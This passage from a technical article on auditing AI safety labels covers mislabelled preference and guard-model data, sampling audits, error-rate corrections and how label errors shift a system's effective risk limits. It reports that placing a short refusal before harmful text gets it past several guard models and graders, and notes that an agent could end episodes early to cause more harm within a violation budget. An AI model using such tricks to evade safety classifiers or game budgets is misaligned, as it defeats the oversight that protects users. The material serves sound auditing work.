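| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Kumar and colleagues call the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF "effectively inverted", citing an example in which the chosen answer helps a driver hide a number plate and the rejected one doesn't. The bottom row suggests that such reversals are rare, although a safe-or-unsafe verdict can't show whether the order is right when both responses are unsafe. The damage therefore depends on how a developer uses the data. In preference training, a pair of unsafe responses can still teach a model which is worse, but not to refuse. If a developer instead trains a classifier and treats "chosen" as "harmless", about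 82% of the harmless labels will be wrong.

GPT-4o-mini also mislabels some responses. On 200 responses that two of the researchers labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it labelled a harmful response safe. This suggests that 82.2% is, if anything, slightly low. But the hand-labelled responses came from models the researchers were testing, not from the two datasets, so its error rates on the datasets may differ.

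The two audits of Helpful and Harmless used different samples and different standards of harm, and one found 43.7% of chosen responses harmful while the other found 6.6%. Kumar and colleagues used only conversations with a single exchange, and their sample is larger than the whole harmless part, so it must include many pairs from the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues also counted any answer that went along with a hostile request as harmful, while GPT-4o-mini applied a policy that covered four kinds of harm. A dataset's error rate is of little use unless the sample and standard are reported with it.

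*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier, often quoted figure: label errors averaging 6.16% across 11 sets of harm labels, with a range from 2.22% to 15.11%. This figure should also be read with caution, because the algorithm flags a label that differs from the labels of similar texts, and people did not check all the flags. The highest rate was for Anthropic's harmless data, mainly because the researchers had split each pair into one "harmful" and one "harmless" conversation.

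Zhu and colleagues had people check a sample of online comments labelled for toxicity. The reviewers judged 415 labels wrong among 1,000 comments that the algorithm had flagged, and 189 wrong among 1,000 that it had not. The algorithm had flagged under 5% of this dataset, so if the reviewers were right, about 20% of the dataset's toxicity labels were wrong and the algorithm caught only about a tenth of those errors. The 6.16% is therefore best read as the share of labels that one algorithm flagged in 2023.

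### Relabelling difficult prompts

The clearest way to find wrong labels is to have people relabel the same cases without seeing the original labels. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paved with True Intents* for part of WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and used them to score the rest. They then selected prompts with an average predicted harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65, which were the hardest for the classifiers. Six university students described in a sentence what the user was trying to achieve and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". After the researchers removed unusable annotations, 1,275 prompts remained.

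When the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, the new labels matched the originals for 72.5% of prompts. Another 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of harmful prompts rose by only about 3 percentage points.

Disagreement was more common for adversarial prompts, which disguise a request, for example as fiction or role play. The labels of 18.7% of these prompts changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts. If the new labels are right, the original ones missed more harm in adversarial prompts than in others. This differential error would teach a guard model to let disguised requests through.

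These percentages do not describe WildGuardMix as a whole, because the researchers deliberately picked difficult prompts. The new labels may also be wrong. The students' agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The request for an insult about a hairy back comes from this dataset. A student rated it "completely harmful", but another rater might well call it safe.

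Ferrao and colleagues therefore tested which labels were more useful by training the same classifier on the same prompts, once with each set of labels. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The new labels raised the average score on separate test data from 0.800 to 0.811. This is weak evidence that the new labels are better overall, and it doesn't show which of the changed labels were errors.

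### One label for a whole episode

Raters often judge a whole episode because judging every step would take too long. A training method that needs a label for each step may then copy the episode's label to every step. In Anthropic's Red-Team data, people rated whole conversations for harm. Zhu and colleagues split these conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. As a result, the label "harmful" is on an exchange in which a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help.

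In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) deliberately use such labels in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches a simulated robot or car complete an episode, which the method then divides into segments of equal length. The evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and RLSF gives every step the label of its segment. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, every unsafe step is labelled unsafe, so sensitivity is 1, and the only errors are false alarms on safe steps that share a segment with an unsafe one.

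RLSF relies on seeing the same situation many times. A classifier estimates the probability that an action in a given situation is safe as

safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances),

where a safe appearance is one in a segment marked safe. The method treats the action as unsafe if this estimate is below one half. A safe step that sometimes shares a segment with harm still gets the right verdict, as long as it appears more often in safe segments.

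Longer segments therefore cause more false alarms. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. In a segment of 10 steps, the chance that a safe step is labelled unsafe because of another step in the segment is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. In a segment of 100 steps, it is 63%. From 70 steps onwards it exceeds one half, so with enough data the classifier would treat every step as unsafe. Shorter segments avoid this but require more work from the evaluator.

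Chirra and colleagues prove that the method never underestimates the true cost of a system's behaviour, given a faultless evaluator and enough data to cover every situation. A system that stays within its limit under the estimated costs therefore also stays within it under the true costs. The overestimate equals how often the system visits safe steps that appear mostly in unsafe segments, and it is certain to be zero only when each segment is a single step. The researchers report that the method performed nearly as well as training with the true costs in several simulated tasks.

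The guarantee has limits that matter for an audit. If the evaluator overlooks a collision, RLSF marks every step of that segment safe, including the collision. False alarms are also more common for events that tend to happen near harm. Drivers often brake just before a crash, so braking may appear mostly in unsafe segments and be mistaken for a danger in itself, much as it is when a developer uses hard braking as a proxy for crashes. The guarantee also assumes that the designer sets a limit on total cost. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty for each recorded harm, false alarms on braking could make the system prefer not to brake.

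An auditor can test for this problem by having someone label each step in a few harmful episodes. If all 200 steps in those episodes carry the harm label but only 5 are harmful, the other 195 labels are false alarms.

### Automated graders that respond to wording

An automated grader can make the same mistake every time a reply comes with certain wording. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this in September 2026 with 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public benchmark. They added fixed text before or after each reply, left the reply itself unchanged, and compared eight graders' verdicts with and without the addition. Because the harmful replies remained intact, a change in their verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" was a grader error.

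The largest such effect came from a short refusal placed before harmful text. With this addition, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 of its 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" (19.9%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 24%). It also changed two verdicts on harmful replies from "safe" to "unsafe", leaving its sensitivity on the 300 harmful replies at 78%, down from 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.4% of its correct verdicts in the same test. The guard model Llama Guard 4 changed 8.3%, and 12.3% with a different addition. For another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, no addition had an effect larger than the model's ordinary inconsistency.

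GPT-4o-mini changes its verdict on only 0.5% of replies when it grades exactly the same text several times, so chance can't explain the result. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each altered reply lowered the rate only to 18.2%. A shorter prompt with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content lowered the same model's rate much further, to 1.7%. The original prompt already had a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe, so including a sensible instruction doesn't guarantee that a grader will follow it.

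The errors also depended on the kind of harm. The refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 46% of the disinformation replies and on none of the 17 about malware. Kumar and colleagues used the same model to clean their preference data, so harmful responses that open with a refusal may have stayed in the data labeled "safe". However, they gave the model different instructions, so its error rate may have been different.

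Zhou and colleagues had people check 100 of the changed verdicts, across several graders and in both directions, and confirmed that the grader was wrong in 90. In the other 10, the benchmark had labelled the reply a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. The general-purpose graders were small or mid-sized models, and the replies came from much older ones, which limits how far the figures generalize. The added text also contained more than a refusal, so the experiment can't isolate the refusal's effect.

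Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a probable cause in guard models' training data. In August 2026 they examined the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, and all were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, a similar dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". The pattern probably reflects how developers build such datasets. They often get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without it. A guard model can then do well in training by learning that refusals are harmless, without learning what to do when harmful content follows one.

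To test this explanation, Feng and colleagues added three versions of a refusal to the start of harmful responses and counted how often at least one version changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful". As a control, they added three sentences that weren't refusals, including an irrelevant fact about France. The bottom two models in the table were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, which include a wider variety of safe responses.

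| Guard model | Harmful responses that a refusal got past the guard | Same, with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B, trained on GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B, trained on GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The denominator is all harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard-7B originally caught 67% of the harmful responses, so adding a refusal undid more than half of its correct detections. The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models differ in more than their training data.

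This fault comes from a kind of case missing from the dataset, so relabelling would not expose it. All 10,651 labels may be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. An auditor can look for the fault by counting harmful and harmless labels separately for responses with and without some feature of wording, such as a refusal, a disclaimer or a polite opening. If one of the four counts is zero or close to it, the grader has had almost no chance to learn to tell the feature from the harm. The next step is to collect or write examples of the missing kind, have people label them and measure the grader's sensitivity on them separately.

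## Measuring the error rates with an audit

Tracing individual labels shows how errors arise, but not how common they are. To measure that, an auditor can run a *reference audit*, in which careful reviewers relabel a sample of cases and the auditor compares the ordinary labels with theirs. Harm is usually rare, and the missed harms are scattered among thousands of cases labelled harmless, so an affordable audit may find only a handful of them.

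### Setting the reference standard

After deciding what the label is for and before relabelling starts, the auditor should write down what evidence reviewers will see and what happens to cases they can't decide. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), which audited the reference answers in a set of database questions, fixed its decision rule before any human label existed. Fixing the rules first stops an auditor from adjusting the definition of an error to suit the results.

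An audit's evidence should come from outside the process being audited. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often language models recommend films, toys and businesses that don't exist in a catalogue. A matching program decided whether each title was real, and a person checked each decision against a list of possible catalogue entries. In the first round the program supplied these lists, so the person could never find a match that the program had overlooked. As a result, the program appeared to recognise 100% of the real titles in the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels and drew up new lists from a separate index. A log audit has the same flaw if reviewers read only the log.

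### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately

In the earlier example, the labels mark 218 of 10,000 episodes as harmful. Suppose the auditor relabels all 218 and a random 1,000 of the other 9,782. In a typical draw the reviewers would find the following:

| Original label | Episodes | Relabelled | Found harmful | Episodes each one stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 218 | 218 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
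| Harmless | 9,782 | 1,000 | 8 | 9.78 | 78 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,218 | 128 | | 198 |

The weights in the fifth column are essential for estimating sensitivity, the share of harms that were labeled as harms. The weighted estimate is 120 of 198, or 61%, but leaving out the weights would raise it to 120 of 128, or 94%.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, show how large this correction can be. They tested automated graders that search transcripts of AI agents for flaws in the test the agents were taking. One grader, built on GPT-5.4, flagged 14 of the 20 unclear answer formats that reviewers confirmed. But the reviewers had checked a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts, so each missed flaw they found represented many others in transcripts they hadn't checked. Weighting for this lowered the grader's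 estimated sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.25.

Separate sampling improves the estimate of the false-alarm rate, f, much more than the estimate of sensitivity. If the auditor instead drew 1,218 episodes at random from the whole 10,000, about 24 would be truly harmful, and the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 0.4 to 0.8. This is only slightly wider than the interval from the separate samples, because both designs find missed harms at about the same rate. But the random sample would contain only about 12 false alarms, compared with 98 in the separate samples, and the interval for f would be roughly 0.5–1.8% instead of 0.8–1.2%.

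Any further effort should therefore go into unflagged cases. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, reviewers checked all 73 questions flagged as suspect, 40 of 130 that the researchers had examined without flagging, and 40 of 305 that nobody had reason to examine. Three quarters of the variance in the overall estimate came from the unexamined group. A second detector can help by picking out suspicious unflagged cases for the auditor to sample more heavily, as long as the auditor also samples some of the rest.

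### Relabelling blind

Reviewers who see the original label tend to agree with it, which hides missed harms and makes the labels look more accurate than they are. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited an automated pipeline's labels on 1,000 research papers and showed its reviewer the source material but not the pipeline's labels or reasons. Cases should also appear in random order, because a reviewer who knows whether a case was flagged can guess the answer. In the example, 55% of flagged episodes are harmful, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

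Many audits don't follow this rule. Mohl and colleagues let reviewers of their final test set see the graders' output, and Ravikumar's form displayed the verdict being tested. Ravikumar later had 59 items relabelled with the verdict hidden, and 95% of the labels stayed the same. This is weak evidence that showing the verdict didn't bias the labels, because the lists of catalogue entries had also changed and the test had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

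### Estimating s and f

The audit found only eight missed harms, and another random sample of 1,000 unflagged episodes could easily contain five or twelve. The standard 95% interval for a count of 8 runs from 3.5 to 15.8. Multiplying by 9.78 gives between 34 and 154 missed harms in the full set, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 120/274 = 0.44 to 120/154 = 0.78. An audit of more than 1,200 episodes is therefore too small to show whether the labels miss about a quarter of all harm or more than half. Relabelling 4,000 unflagged episodes would narrow the range to about 0.51–0.68.

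Mohl and colleagues reckon that a usable estimate of sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed violations, which means screening about 1,000 transcripts even when one in ten contains a violation. They confirmed between 10 and 62 violations for each type of flaw. For the type with only 10, the interval for the GPT-5.4 grader's sensitivity ran from 0.42 to 1.

If an audit finds no missed harm in *n* randomly chosen unflagged episodes, the true share of missed harms among such episodes could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. With 1,000 episodes audited, the full set could contain as many as 29 missed harms, and sensitivity could be as low as 0.80.

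Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), two experts labelled the same 84 runs of web-browsing agents and agreed on 89% of them. Mistakes distort the estimate most in the unflagged sample. If reviewers wrongly call just 1% of harmless episodes harmful, the sample will yield about 10 false missed harms alongside the 8 real ones, and the estimated sensitivity will fall from 0.61 to about 0.40. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent missed harm, with some ordinary episodes mixed in so that the reviewer can't tell which ones the first reviewer called harmful.

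If the reviewers' own error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them, but the estimate will be less precise than one from perfect reviewers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that imperfect reviewers multiply the variance by about 1/J², where J is their Youden's J. Reviewers with a J of 0.8 would have to label about 56% more cases to reach the same precision.

### Correcting a reported harm rate

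Once an audit has measured s and f, the auditor may want to correct the harm rate in a new batch that nobody has relabelled. The relation derived earlier was

reported rate = f + (s − f) × true rate.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

**true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).**

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978. With a reported rate of 2.18%, it gives (0.0218 − 0.01) / 0.59 = 2.0%. (For the audited batch itself the formula is unnecessary, since the table above already gives 198 harms in 10,000.)

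When harm is rare, a tiny error in f can ruin the estimate:

| Assumed f | Estimated true rate, with s = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.8% |
| 0.010 | 2.0% |
| 0.015 | 1.2% |
| 0.020 | 0.3% |
| 0.025 | −0.6% |

Raising f by half a percentage point lowers the estimated number of correct reports from 120 to about 70. Errors in s matter much less. If s were 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.6, the estimate would be 2.4% or 1.7%. Estimating f to within 0.002 takes about 9,500 harmless cases, and even then the estimate could be between 1.7% and 2.3%.

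Negative estimates do occur in practice. Ravikumar applied the correction to four models' rates of invented titles, using 201 human judgements spread over three catalogues. For the film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to the sample, which contained only three titles that were really missing from that catalogue. The published figures suggest that the estimate of the other error rate, f, was just as unreliable. The automated grader made one mistake on 43 film titles, apparently by rejecting one of the 40 real ones. That puts f at 2.5%, above three of the four reported rates (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%) and just below the fourth (2.7%). A single title may therefore have made the three corrected rates negative. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main finding.

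A negative estimate means that the audit is too small to distinguish the harm rate from zero, not that harm is absent, and rounding the estimate up to 0% would conceal this. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, handles the problem sensibly. It confirms some violations with a mechanical check and applies the correction only to the remaining cases, which an automated grader judges. Its headline results are the mechanically confirmed rate, which is a lower bound, and the uncorrected total. It reports the corrected figure only to show how much the grader's errors might matter.

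Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J²,

where p is the reported rate among n labelled episodes, r is the true rate, and the audit contained m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful cases. The first term is the sampling error in the new batch, and the other two come from not knowing f and s exactly. Dividing by J² magnifies all three. When the auditor can choose the mix of cases, the example's error rates make the variance smallest with about ten harmless cases for each harmful one.

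Suppose an earlier random audit covered 1,000 episodes, 20 of them harmful, and the new batch has 10,000. The corrected rate is then 2.0% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. If reviewers relabelled 1,000 episodes from the new batch and ignored the ordinary labels, the margin would be only 0.9 points. When Lee and colleagues used language models to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, human labels alone would also have given more precise estimates than the corrected automated labels, for all seven models they tried. On an easier benchmark, the corrected automated labels were more precise. When harm is rare and the labels are mediocre, relabelling part of the new batch is usually a better use of money than correcting the ordinary labels.

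Some corrections do not divide by J. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the rate calculated from the automated labels and adds the average gap between human and automated labels in a random audited sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the labels are perfect. The paper also tests several corrections on real preference data with 40 to 50 human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them nearly useless, while the best methods gave widths of 0.27 to 0.30. One of those methods estimates the true rate separately among flagged and unflagged cases, then weights the two rates by group size, as in the audit table.

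The more precise methods require the audited sample to come from the batch whose rate they estimate. Rogan–Gladen requires only that s and f stay the same between the audit and the new batch, so it remains unbiased if harm becomes rarer. Training can change s and f too, so this advantage may not hold for a system in training.

### Testing whether the errors depend on the action

Overall accuracy can't reveal differential error. Suppose the labels are wrong in 20 of 1,000 episodes for each of two actions, so both have 98% accuracy. If all the errors for action A are missed harms and all those for B are false alarms, A looks 2 percentage points safer than it is and B looks 2 points more dangerous, so the comparison is wrong by 4 points. The bias in a comparison comes from the difference between the two groups' signed errors, a result that *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026)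 traces to epidemiology. The auditor therefore has to estimate s and f for each action.

Detecting a difference in sensitivity is expensive. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting one, using a test that gives a false alert 5% of the time when there is no difference.

| Sensitivity for the two actions | True harms needed per action | Random episodes per action at 2% harm |
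|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 29 | 1,450 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 79 | 3,950 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 354 | 17,700 |

The first row follows from the usual approximation, 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.3² = 28.8. If there are no false alarms, a difference of 0.6 against 0.9 makes one of two equally dangerous actions look 50% more dangerous than the other. Detecting even this large a difference takes 2,900 relabelled episodes in total, so a small audit that finds "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the rates are equal. For example, if the labels catch 12 of 20 harms for one action and 15 of 20 for the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to 0.44. An audit report should always include this interval, because it shows how large a bias the audit has not ruled out.

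A difference in sensitivity may also arise because the two actions came up in different tasks, some harder to judge. If both were tried on the same tasks, the auditor can separate these explanations with *McNemar's test*. Suppose two versions of an agent both caused harm on the same 40 tasks. The labels recorded both harms on 20 tasks, only version A's on 3, only version B's on 13, and neither on 4. If the errors didn't depend on the version, each of the 16 tasks with only one recorded harm would be equally likely to favor either version. A split of 13 to 3 or more uneven, in either direction, would then happen only about 2% of the time, so the labels are probably less sensitive to version A's harms.

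Li used a test of this kind for many agents at once. Thirty-five coding agents had each tried to fix the same 250 software bugs, and three language models judged whether each fix worked. Li took attempts at the same bug with the same true outcome and shuffled which agent had made them. If a grader's errors depended only on the bug and the outcome, the differences between agents would be about as large after shuffling as before. For all three graders, the real data showed larger differences between agents than any of 9,999 shuffles. GPT-6 Sol, for example, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent. The graders were more likely to accept failed fixes from stronger agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.82.

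If a failed fix counts as harm, these graders miss more harm from more capable agents, so an audit of one agent isn't a safe substitute for an audit of the next. The true outcomes came from automated software tests, which are also sometimes wrong, and no human has reviewed the fixes yet. But test errors could explain the whole pattern only if they correlated closely with the agents' ability.

The matched tests show whether the action itself affects the errors, but the unmatched difference also matters for training. If one action's harms are harder to spot because of the tasks it is used for, its recorded harm will still be too low.

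### Planting known violations

An auditor can plant violations instead of searching for them. Planting 29 for each action is enough to run the comparison in the first row of the table without relabelling 2,900 episodes. With 100 planted violations of one kind, an estimated sensitivity of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors, such as wrong medication doses, in records of clinical actions. The best language models scored 0.81 on a measure of how well they told faulty records from sound ones, and combining six models raised this only to about 0.85. If 1% of real records contained a fault, only 25% of the best model's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% of records did. Assuming that the 0.81 is Youden's J, these percentages imply a sensitivity of about 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%.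 A grader can therefore score well on a test with planted errors even when most of its warnings in ordinary use would be wrong.

Planted violations measure sensitivity only to violations like the planted ones. People tend to plant obvious faults, while the harms that labels miss in practice are often ones nobody thought of. Mohl and colleagues used artificial violations while developing their graders, because real ones were scarce, but excluded them when measuring performance. It is probably best to copy real incidents, vary the wording and setting, and report the results separately for each kind of harm. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires harmless cases from ordinary traffic.

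The planted violation should also enter the process as early as possible. Driving a warehouse robot into a padded dummy tests the bumper switch, the transmission and the database together, whereas adding a "collision" line to the log tests only the database. After the test, auditors have to remove the planted cases from the training data.

### Comparing several raters without a reference standard

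In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their method needs several labels for each case and assumes that raters make errors independently among cases with the same true label. This means that when one rater misses the harm in a truly harmful case, the others are no more likely to miss it, and the same holds for false alarms in harmless cases.

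There must be at least three raters because two give too few independent numbers to solve for all the unknowns. With two raters there are five unknowns: the true harm rate, and an s and an f for each rater. Their labels can form four patterns (both harmful, only the first, only the second, neither), but the shares of the four patterns add up to 1, so only three are independent. With three raters there are seven unknowns and eight patterns, which give seven independent shares, as many as there are unknowns.

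This assumption makes the equations solvable. If the errors are independent, two raters' labels vary together only because both raters respond to real harm, and the covariance of raters 1 and 2 is r(1 − r)J₁J₂. Three raters give three such covariances. Multiplying the two that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third gives r(1 − r)J₁², which doesn't depend on the other raters. The remaining unknowns can then be calculated from how often each rater calls a case harmful and how often all three call the same case harmful.

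A program starts by guessing the true labels by majority vote, estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three labels are necessary and sufficient, provided each is informative, which for harm labels means that J isn't zero. The auditor must also assume that most raters do better than chance, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped.

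Correlated errors can make the result badly wrong. Suppose three automated graders all catch the same 120 of 200 harms, all miss the other 80 because those begin with a polite refusal, and never raise a false alarm. Because the graders agree on every episode, the method would estimate that all three are perfect and that the harm rate is 1.2%, when their sensitivity is actually 0.6 and the harm rate is 2%. Adding more graders with the same weakness would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

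Language models often share weaknesses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave 1,000 items to nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) gives likely reasons for the correlation, including shared training text and models trained on one another's output. If the errors can be correlated in any way, the data can at most narrow the error rates to a range. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that, for labels that cover several categories at once, three labels are not enough to determine the error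 rates when two of them remain dependent given the truth.

Human raters also tend to miss the same harms, because everyone tends to catch blatant harm and overlook subtle harm. It helps to combine sources that fail for different reasons, such as a collision sensor, customers' complaints and a person watching the video. A small reference audit can then test the assumption that the sources miss harms independently. Among the confirmed harms, the auditor checks whether one source misses a larger share of those another source missed than of those it caught. If so, the method will probably overestimate sensitivity.

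### Searching for wrong labels automatically

The predictions of a model trained on faulty labels can help to find the errors, but a large model eventually memorises its training labels, and its predictions then agree with the wrong ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that still works after memorisation. It uses the gradient, which records how each of the model's parameters would have to change to fit an example's label better. Memorising a label makes its gradient smaller but largely preserves the pattern across the parameters.

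For each example, the method takes the absolute value of each entry in the gradient and rescales these values so that they add up to 1. It then finds the class, other than the labelled one, whose average pattern is most similar to the result. It recalculates the pattern as if the example belonged to that class, and flags the label if the new pattern is closer to that class's average than the original pattern was to the labelled class's average. The method needs no correct labels or further training, and it checks 5,000 images in under half a minute.

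The share of labels it flags is not the share that are wrong. The two are related by

share flagged = true share wrong × recall / precision,

where recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags and precision is the share of its flags that are right. On one set of images, people had mislabelled 39.4%. The method flagged 28.9%, with a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.97, so nearly all its flags were right but it missed more than a quarter of the errors. *Confident learning*, an older method that trains extra models and looks for labels their predictions contradict, came closer to the true share on average (93% of it, against 74%) but raised more false flags.

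The new method is much weaker on text than on images, which matters for chatbots. Such methods can be scored by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.95 on images and 0.72 on text. Once the text models had memorised their labels, the method usually flagged only 1% to 12% of labels when nearly 40% were wrong. Early in training, it counted errors far better on three of the four text tasks, flagging 40% to 47% of labels. An auditor who has a choice should therefore use an early copy of the model.

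Errors in harm labels can also be harder to find than those in these tests because they can be rarer. The test datasets had between 5% and 60% wrong labels, whereas in the running example only 178 of 10,000 labels are wrong, or 1.8%. The method flagged 1% of one image set with no known errors, and the same rate would produce about 100 false flags in the example. It would also probably miss a kind of harm that is *always* labelled harmless, because the model would have learned to class such cases as harmless. The flags are still useful for deciding what to relabel first. An auditor can put the flagged labels in a separate group and check many of them, but needs a random sample of the remaining cases to estimate how many errors the search missed.

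## Calculating how the errors move the risk a system accepts

Once an audit has measured a label's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, an auditor can calculate the system's effective risk limit. The calculations start from the relation derived earlier:

reported risk = f + (s − f) × true risk.

Training brings the reported risk within the limit, and solving for the true risk gives the limit the system actually follows. The formulas below assume that the system fits its labels perfectly and, at first, that the error is nondifferential.

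### Probability thresholds

A blocking classifier trained on harm labels learns to predict how likely a case is to be *labelled* harmful. If it blocks at a predicted probability of t, it lets a case through whenever f + (s − f) × true risk is below t. Rearranging gives

**effective threshold = (t − f) / (s − f).**

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with the stated threshold in place of the reported rate. Suppose the threshold is 5%. If the labels miss 40% of harm and never raise a false alarm, the classifier lets through cases with a true risk of up to 0.05 / 0.6 = 8.3%. If the labels catch all harm but wrongly mark 2% of harmless cases, it blocks at 0.03 / 0.98 = 3.1%. Other combinations of errors turn the same 5% into the following:

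| Sensitivity | f = 0 | f = 1% | f = 2% | f = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 8.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 2.8% |

At f = 5% the classifier would block everything, because even a perfectly safe case would have a reported risk of 5%.

The two kinds of error cancel where the reported and true risks are equal, which is at about 2.4% with the running example's labels (s = 0.6 and f = 0.01). With these labels, a filter with a stated threshold of 5% accepts true risks up to 6.8%, while one with a stated threshold of 2% accepts them only up to 1.7%, so the same labels can make one filter too lax and another too strict.

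High thresholds move much further. Many classifiers block at 50%, which corresponds to a true risk of 83% with these labels. A threshold above 60% would never block anything, since even certain harm has a reported risk of only 60%. Menon and colleagues prove that a 50% threshold still corresponds to a true risk of 50% if missed harm and false alarms have equal rates, even when that shared rate varies from case to case. Every other threshold shifts under these errors. If both rates are 10%, for example, a true risk of 5% corresponds to a reported risk of 14%, and a filter that kept its 5% threshold would block every case.

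### Violation budgets

A designer may instead allow d recorded violations over H labelled steps. If V of the steps are truly harmful, the labels record sV of them on average and raise f(H − V) false alarms, which makes fH + (s − f)V in total. Keeping this total within d limits the true violations to

**effective budget = (d − fH) / (s − f).**

With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, the results are:

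| Errors in the labels | True violations allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| 40% of harm missed | 41.7 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 15.2 |
| False-alarm rate of 2.5% | 0 |
| 40% of harm missed and a false-alarm rate of 1% | 25.4 |

The errors in the last row cancel only by coincidence. With the same labels, a budget of 10 would allow no violations and a budget of 50 would allow 68.

The false alarms also use up more of the budget as an episode gets longer. If the labels catch all harm and f is 1%, a budget of 25 leaves room for 5 true violations in 2,000 steps, 15 in 1,000 and 20 in 500. A system that can end its episodes early can therefore cause more harm per step and stay within the budget. The rate allowed over 500 steps is almost three times the rate allowed over 1,000. Stating the budget as a rate per labelled step avoids this particular problem.

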